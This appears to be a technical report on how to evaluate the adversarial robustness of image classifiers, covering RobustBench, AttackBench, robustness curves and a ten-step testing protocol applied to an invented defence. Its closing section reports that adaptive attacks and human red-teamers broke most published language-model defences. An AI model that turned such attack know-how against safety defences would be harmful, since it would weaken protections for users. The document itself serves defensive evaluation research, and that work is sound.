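A robust classifier may exist and still be impossible to learn from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of artificial datasets. In each dataset, the sign of one input value gives the correct class, but a small perturbation can flip that sign. Other values, which small perturbations cannot flip, also determine the class, but through a rule that differs between datasets. A simple learning algorithm reaches 100% clean accuracy by using the fragile value, and every dataset has a classifier with 100%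 robust accuracy. Yet every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the family, because the training examples do not reveal enough of the robust rule.

Real images present a milder version of this difficulty. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to some image of another class than to other images of its own class. A learner then has to group distant images together while separating closer ones.

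*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) measures label sharpness, or how abruptly the class changes between similar images. Across natural and medical datasets, networks trained on data with sharper labels tended to have a larger rise in loss under attack. The attack was FGSM, a single-step method, so the result may partly reflect how well a single step works on each dataset.

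### The same pictures at different sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, separated image size from image content. They shrank each of three collections of large images to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained 16 models per size. They used white-box PGD to find the smallest distortion that fooled each model on 90% of images, and compared the most robust model at each size.

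Distortion was measured as the mean squared change per value. Multiplying this by the number of values and taking the square root gives the L2 length of the change. Comparing the datasets by L2 length leads to a different conclusion.

| Pictures | Size | Mean squared change | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 64 × 64 | 0.000316 | 1.97 |
| Food | 400 × 400 | 0.0000568 | 5.22 |
| AI-generated, sorted by generator | 64 × 64 | 0.0000711 | 0.93 |
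| AI-generated, sorted by generator | 400 × 400 | 0.00000308 | 1.22 |

As the images grow, the change per value falls about sixfold for the food pictures and more than twentyfold for the AI-generated ones, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations become easier to make. But the total length of the perturbation rises in both cases. With an L2 budget of 2, the attack would succeed on about 90% of the small food pictures but on fewer of the large ones. The effect of image size on vulnerability therefore depends on whether the budget limits the change per value or the total length.

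Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the networks. The attack has white-box access and can take up to 5,000 gradient steps per image, so a shortage of queries, which probably affects Square Attack, is unlikely to explain the trend.

Two models tested on the same dataset can also differ in robustness because they were trained on different data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. For CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, more data added little robustness without quality control. The number of training images is therefore a poor way to adjust for differences in training data.

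### Accuracy over many budgets

Testing at a single perturbation budget gives only one point on a robustness curve. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting the share of errors at every perturbation size. Risse and colleagues did this for small CIFAR-10 networks and found that the networks' ranking depends on the budget. The table gives their error rates as accuracies.

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
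|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first among the four defences at a budget of 1/255 and last at 8/255. Testing a few more budgets would not always show which defence is more robust. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset on which one classifier is better at every budget in the first list and another is better at every budget in the second. Of the 22 robustness papers from 2019 and 2020 that they checked, 12 reported only one budget.

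Curves make datasets easier to compare because the reader can choose the budget. The evaluator could also mark half the smallest distance between classes on each curve, to show how close the attack comes to the point where some errors are unavoidable.

The median smallest perturbation reduces the curve to one number, the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) object in *AttackBench* that the median does not reflect results at larger budgets, where a badly implemented attack may keep failing. The median also depends on which images are included. For the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack's median is below 8/255 if images misclassified before the attack are included as successes at distance zero, and slightly above 8/255 if only correctly classified images are included.

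Another summary is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. Cinà and colleagues warn that these areas are not comparable between models with different clean accuracies, because each curve starts at the model's clean accuracy. Suppose the accuracy of two models falls in a straight line to zero at a budget of 10/255, starting from 95% for one and 60% for the other. The first model's area is more than one and a half times as large, although both models keep the same share of their initially correct predictions at every budget.

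Cinà and colleagues use the area to measure how good an attack is. They take the smallest perturbation that any of their attacks found for each image, and compute

optimality = (ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) ÷ (ρε₀ − area under the best combined curve)

Here ρ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the combined attacks reduce accuracy to zero. If ρ is 0.8, ε₀ is 10, and the areas are 4 for one attack and 3 for the combination, the attack's optimality is (8 − 4) ÷ (8 − 3) = 0.8. Computing this score separately for each dataset would show on which datasets an attack is weak over the whole range of budgets. The score does not account for any perturbations that all the attacks miss.

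If an attack misestimates robustness, the curves and medians computed from it will be wrong too, and the error can vary with the perturbation budget. Exact calculations by Tjeng and colleagues on MNIST showed that PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was nearly right at the smallest budget but far too high at the largest, so a curve from PGD alone would have fallen too slowly. A small gap between two models, such as 8% against 9% in the table above, could also reverse under a better attack. Evaluators can reduce these risks by keeping the smallest perturbation that any of several attacks finds for each image. For query attacks on large images, they can also raise the query limit until the curve stops falling.

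## Benchmarks and evaluation protocols

A shared benchmark fixes the dataset, the perturbation budget and the attacks in advance, so developers cannot pick the conditions that suit their defence. Croce and colleagues reviewed several earlier attempts when they designed RobustBench. DEEPSEC, a platform that combined many attacks with many defences, averaged accuracy over the attacks. If three attacks leave a model with 90%, 85% and 45% accuracy, the average is 73%, although an attacker would use the third. A leaderboard built on RayS, a label-only query attack, tended to overestimate robustness even compared with the developers' own tests. RobustML collected claims of robustness and relied on volunteers to test them, but few did. Two competitions at the NeurIPS conference ended at a deadline, so they did not cover later defences.

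### How RobustBench scores a defence

RobustBench runs the same strong attacks on every entry and also accepts lower accuracy figures from anyone who finds a better attack. Its separate leaderboards for L-infinity and L2 perturbations assume a white-box attacker and use the budgets given at the start of this report. A third kind of leaderboard covers common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, which involve no attacker. The score there is the average accuracy over all corruption types and severities.

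Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence:

- Models whose gradient with respect to the input is generally zero, for example because they round the input to a few levels. Gradient attacks cannot work on them, and attacks without gradients are weaker.
- Models with random steps. The prediction for one image can change from run to run, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes, and averaging the gradient over the randomness is not always enough.
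- Models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Computing a gradient through that process is very expensive or impossible.

Such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and no standard test works well on all of them. Excluding them makes the scores more reliable but leaves out whole families, including purification with randomly sampled noise. A defence missing from the list may be strong or weak. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can be useful, since some robustness certificates depend on it, and say they will relax the rules if reliable standard tests appear.

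Developers who submit a model must describe it in a public paper and share its weights with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers can list a model temporarily without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified and may remove it later.

AutoAttack warns that its result may be unreliable if Square Attack, its black-box component, lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level reached by the white-box attacks. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that means more than 20 additional misclassified images. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing k-Winners-Take-All, where Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten points beyond the white-box attacks.

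The warning can fail to appear when robustness is overestimated, as happened with the MeanSparse models. Suppose a model keeps 75% accuracy under the white-box attacks, Square Attack breaks no further images, and the true robust accuracy is 65%. The gradient is misleading, but Square Attack is too weak to reveal this, so no warning appears. RobustBench therefore ranks models by the lowest known accuracy rather than by AutoAttack's figure.

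### The leading entries

The table shows the leading models in December 2026. The CIFAR-10 entries come from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 page, and the other rows come from the list of models that Croce and colleagues offer for download. The full ImageNet leaderboard may include a few models that are not available for download.

| Dataset and budget | Leading model | Published | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
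|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | MIMIR Swin-L | December 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model comes from a study of how robustness grows with model size and training data. It leads the second-placed model by 0.61 points, or 61 images. On ImageNet, the top model leads the runner-up, another Swin-L with 59.56%, by only 0.12 points, or six of the 5,000 images used in the evaluation. That difference is too small to justify calling the first model more robust than the second.

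No CIFAR-10 entry dates from 2025 or 2026. Progress may have slowed, or developers may have stopped submitting, so the top entries are only the best of those submitted.

Robust accuracy also does not measure how much a defence reduces clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with that of ordinarily trained models. The size of the loss depends heavily on the comparison.

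| Leaderboard | Average loss against the best ordinary model | Average loss against a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

About half of the architecture matches are approximate, because nobody had published the exact network's accuracy under ordinary training. With exact matches only, the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points. Matching architectures gives a better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, while the first comparison matters to a company that could deploy any model. The ImageNet leader has 12.4 points less clean accuracy than the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison, but 2.1 points more than the ordinary ResNet-50 that RobustBench lists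 as a baseline.

Bunzel names a MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10 based on its accuracy under AutoAttack, although its accuracy under the adaptive attack is lower. The leaderboard column with the lowest known accuracy is the one to read when quoting results.

High L-infinity robustness does not guarantee good performance in bad weather. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model classifies 74.4% of images correctly in the heaviest artificial fog, while three L-infinity models classify 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, however. Averaged over all the corruptions, one of the stronger L-infinity models reaches 82.8%, compared with 73.5% for the ordinary model and 92.8% for the best model on the corruption leaderboard.

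### Ranking attacks with AttackBench

RobustBench compares defences under a fixed attack, whereas AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, compares gradient-based attacks on a fixed set of models, so evaluators can see which attacks are worth running.

Papers that introduce attacks often give them different amounts of computation. Giving each attack the same number of iterations does not solve this, because one iteration may need a single pass through the network or many. AttackBench therefore wraps the model in code that counts every forward and backward pass for each image and stops the attack when it reaches the limit.

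Suppose the limit is 2,000 passes per image. A PGD step uses one forward and one backward pass, so the attacker can run 1,000 steps from one starting point or 100 steps from each of ten. If AutoAttack's first two attacks both failed on an image, they would use all 2,000 passes, and the other two would never run.

The wrapper also keeps the best perturbation found during the run. Many published implementations return the last one, which can be worse. If an attack fools the model at step 60 but the image has crossed back over the decision boundary by step 100, an evaluator who checks only the final image records a failed attack.

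AttackBench scores an attack on each model and averages the scores. It uses the optimality measure described in the section on datasets, which compares the attack's robustness curve with the best curve obtained by combining all the attacks. The five CIFAR-10 models are an undefended network, a certified one, two trained with forms of adversarial training, and k-Winners-Take-All, whose gradients mislead attackers.

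Averaging scores across models guards against attacks tuned to one model, but it can hide a failure. An attack that scores 1.0 on four models and 0.5 on the fifth averages 0.9, the same as one that scores 0.9 on all five. An evaluator testing a defence with masked gradients should look at the score on k-Winners-Take-All before the average.

The scores also depend on which attacks have been tested so far. In the earlier example, an attack with an area of 4 scored 0.8 because the best combined area was 3 and the whole box was 8. If someone adds an attack that lowers the combined area to 2 and the box stays the same, the old attack's score falls to (8 − 4) ÷ (8 − 2), or 0.67.

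Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results. They also found five programming errors, some of which stopped attacks from finishing correctly. Only a few implementations beat all the rest. Papers should therefore give the software library and version as well as the name of the attack. A developer who runs a faulty implementation of PGD will overestimate robustness even with sensible settings.

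### Whether the standard test is too hard

Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a Suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images to an unrealistic degree. In their experiments, simple detectors identified the perturbed images almost perfectly, and people could spot them too. They also found that gradient-based attacks became easier to detect at higher resolutions, so CIFAR-10 results may generalise poorly to larger images. On this view, a model that fails the benchmark might still be safe if a detector screens its inputs.

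AutoAttack, however, is designed only to cause a wrong prediction within the budget, whereas an attacker who knew about the detector would also try to avoid detection. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors and defeated all of them by taking the detector into account. Under such an attack, The Odds are Odd, the detector discussed in the section on adaptive attacks, went from catching most attacks to catching none. Lorenz and colleagues themselves found other attacks that were much harder to detect and succeeded about as often, which weakens the case for relying on a detector that recognises AutoAttack.

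Tramèr (2021) gave a more general reason for doubt in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them*. Suppose a model with a detector is robust at 8/255 on some image x: it accepts x and classifies it correctly, and any perturbed version within 8/255 is either classified correctly or rejected. One can then build a classifier without a detector that is robust at 4/255:

1. Take an image z that lies within 4/255 of x.
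2. Search every image within 4/255 of z for one that the detector accepts.
3. Predict the class that the model gives to that image.

The search must find an input, because x itself lies in the region. That input is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from x, so the model classifies it correctly. The search would take far too long to run, so the argument does not rule out good detectors. But a claim of near-perfect detection at 8/255 implies that a near-perfect classifier at 4/255 exists, and a developer who makes the first claim should have evidence strong enough for the second.

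Lorenz and colleagues make a stronger argument about the choice of budget. A person may notice a perturbation of 8/255 on some images, and there is no principled reason to choose that number over others. This is a reason to report accuracy at several budgets, but it does not make the result at 8/255 wrong.

Another criticism is that white-box evaluations assume access that real attackers may not have. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) used industry cases to argue that real attackers mostly use cheap, simple tactics and that research should pay more attention to costs. If so, white-box accuracy is a poor predictor of the losses a company with a private model will suffer. Djilani and colleagues' finding that transfer attacks from standard surrogates had low success rates suggests the same.

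Black-box accuracy can fall quickly if attackers switch to robust surrogates. Weights can also leak, and many developers publish them. White-box accuracy remains useful as a limit that does not depend on keeping the weights secret. For a private model, it is sensible to report both figures, state the query limit and surrogates used for the black-box figure, and treat that figure as valid only while those assumptions hold.

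### Average instead of worst-case failure

Some users of a classifier have no opponent to worry about. They want to know how often ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise, will cause errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark published in November 2025, measure this as probabilistic robustness. For one image, it is

PR(x) = the probability that f(x + δ) = y, when δ is drawn at random from a stated distribution

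Worst-case robustness depends on whether any allowed perturbation causes an error, while probabilistic robustness depends on the share of perturbations that do. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A misclassifies every image under one random perturbation in a thousand, while model B classifies nine images in ten correctly under every perturbation and misclassifies the tenth under all of them. Model B has the higher worst-case accuracy (90% against 0%), but model A has the lower average error rate under random perturbations (0.1% against 10%).

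| | Average probabilistic robustness | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99.9% | 0% |
| Model B | 90% | 90% |

A is the better choice for a camera on a production line with no attacker, but it offers no protection against an attacker who can search for the one bad perturbation in a thousand.

Robustness measured with random perturbations depends on the distribution they are drawn from. A model may tolerate independent noise at every pixel but fail when a slight change in brightness shifts all the pixels together. The sample size also limits what the evaluator can claim. If 1,000 random perturbations of an image cause no errors, the failure rate is probably below about 0.3%, but it could still be one in ten thousand.

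PRBench covers 229 models, trained with 13 methods on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness more than methods designed for the average case did. The average-case methods kept higher clean accuracy and had a smaller gap between training and test performance. Adversarial training is therefore a good starting point for a developer who expects both noise and attackers, but one who expects only noise may prefer an average-case method for its clean accuracy.

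### A protocol for testing a defence

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for robustness evaluations in 2019, and later work has added to it. The steps below combine the two.

1. **Threat model.** Before running any attack, write down the norm, the main budget, whether attacks are targeted, and what the attacker knows. For query attacks, include the number of queries and what each answer contains.
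2. **Budgets.** Test a range from zero to a budget so large that any image can become any other. Accuracy should fall steadily and end no higher than chance. If it does not, the attack is faulty.
3. **White-box attacks.** Run AutoAttack, then PGD with many steps, several restarts and at least two losses. Name the software and version.
4. **Transfer attacks.** Use an ordinary surrogate and a robust one. If the defence modifies an existing model, use that model as well.
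5. **Query attacks.** Run one attack that uses scores and one that uses only labels. Raise the query limit until accuracy stops falling, or report the curve.
6. **Convergence.** Double the number of steps and check that accuracy hardly changes. Keep the best perturbation from each run, even if a later step lost it.
7. **Adaptive attack.** Once the design is final, look for the part of the defence most likely to obstruct the attacks above, and build an attack around it. Ask someone outside the team to try too, and describe the attempts that failed.
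8. **Worst case per image.** Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack in the threat model.
9. **Sample and uncertainty.** Choose the test images at random and in advance, and keep them out of tuning. Give the number of images and a confidence interval, and compare models on the same images.
10. **Checking.** Save the perturbed images. Use a separate program to confirm their size and the model's predictions, then release the images, code and weights.

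The last step would have caught the oversized perturbations in the first evaluation of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence by Zhang and colleagues.

The ninth step is easy to neglect because attacks are slow and small samples save time. For an accuracy p measured on N random images, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 10 points for 100 images, 3 points for 1,000 and 1 point for 10,000. A tutorial by Croce and colleagues unintentionally shows this effect. It runs two of AutoAttack's attacks on the model by Carmon and colleagues, using the first 50 test images, and gets 52% accuracy. The full AutoAttack is stronger but gives 59.53% on all 10,000 images. The smaller test's figure is lower only because of which images it includes.

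When two attacks or two models are tested on the same images, a paired test is more sensitive than an unpaired one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which studies attacks that change only a few pixels, compares its attack with an existing ensemble on 1,000 or 2,000 CIFAR-10 images per model. For each model, it counts the images that only one of the two broke and applies McNemar's test to those counts. Images that both attacks broke, or that neither did, give no evidence of which attack is stronger.

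### The protocol applied to an invented defence

Suppose a team adds a component called SoftGate, a very steep switch that suppresses faint edges, to the first layer of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The team reports 63.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 under 40 steps of PGD, and an evaluator wants to check the claim. All the numbers in this example are invented.

In the threat model, an attacker who knows everything about the defence makes untargeted L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. The evaluator draws 2,000 test images at random.

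| Test | Images still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,760 | 88.0% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1,260 | 63.0% |
| AutoAttack's white-box attacks | 1,182 | 59.1% |
| All of AutoAttack | 1,170 | 58.5% |
| Square Attack, 20,000 queries | 1,280 | 64.0% |
| Label-only attack, 20,000 queries | 1,420 | 71.0% |
| Transfer from an ordinary network | 1,728 | 86.4% |
| Transfer from an unrelated robust network | 1,520 | 76.0% |
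| Transfer from the network without SoftGate | 1,150 | 57.5% |
| Adaptive attack | 1,040 | 52.0% |
| Worst case per image | 1,020 | 51.0% |

Two results suggest that SoftGate is hiding the gradient. Within AutoAttack, Square Attack broke 12 images that the white-box attacks had missed, and this 0.6-point difference was enough to trigger AutoAttack's warning. Perturbations computed on the network without SoftGate also lowered accuracy more than all of AutoAttack did.

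The evaluator therefore builds an adaptive attack that uses the real defence in the forward pass but substitutes a smoother switch when computing gradients. After 100 steps, 1,062 images survive. The count falls to 1,043 after 200 steps and 1,040 after 400, so it has nearly levelled off. The other attacks together break 20 more images, leaving 1,020 (51.0%) that survive every attack, which is the per-image worst case.

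With the same attack at other budgets, accuracy falls steadily from 71.2% at 4/255 to 17.4% at 16/255 and 0% at 64/255, with no obvious sign of a fault. A check with a separate program confirmed that no saved image exceeds its budget. The 51.0% figure has a sampling error of about ±2.2 points, which covers only the choice of images. A better attack could still lower the figure.

Judging whether SoftGate helps requires comparing it with the network it modifies. Under AutoAttack, the original network still classifies 1,086 of the same images (54.3%) correctly, so SoftGate seems to add 4.2 percentage points. Under the full protocol, the original classifies 1,080 (54.0%) correctly, and SoftGate is 3.0 points worse.

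Both networks withstand the attacks on 930 images, only the original on 150, and only the one with SoftGate on 90. If the component made no difference, the 240 images on which the networks disagree should split about evenly. By McNemar's test, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 150 to 90 is about 1 in 7,000. The margin on this difference is 1.5 points when the results are paired. Treating them as independent samples would give a margin of about 3.1 points, too wide to rule out chance. SoftGate has made the network slightly less robust, and the team's figure of 63.0% was 12 points too high.

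### Language models

Much of this protocol has no direct equivalent for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that the problems are now less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than they were for images. An attacker can raise a pixel value by 1/255 but cannot move a word a small distance towards another, so following a gradient can lead to values that match no word. Researchers have not agreed on a limit on how much an attacker may change, since an attacker may rewrite a whole prompt, and judgements about whether an answer is harmful can be wrong. It is also harder to predict which attack will be strongest. For images, it is usually a well-run gradient attack, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that gradient methods were still unreliable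 on language models and that human testers often did better than automated attacks. They tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low success rate from one automated attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. Evaluators can still state what the attacker may do, give every attack the same amount of computation, adapt attacks to the defence and count the worst result for each test case.
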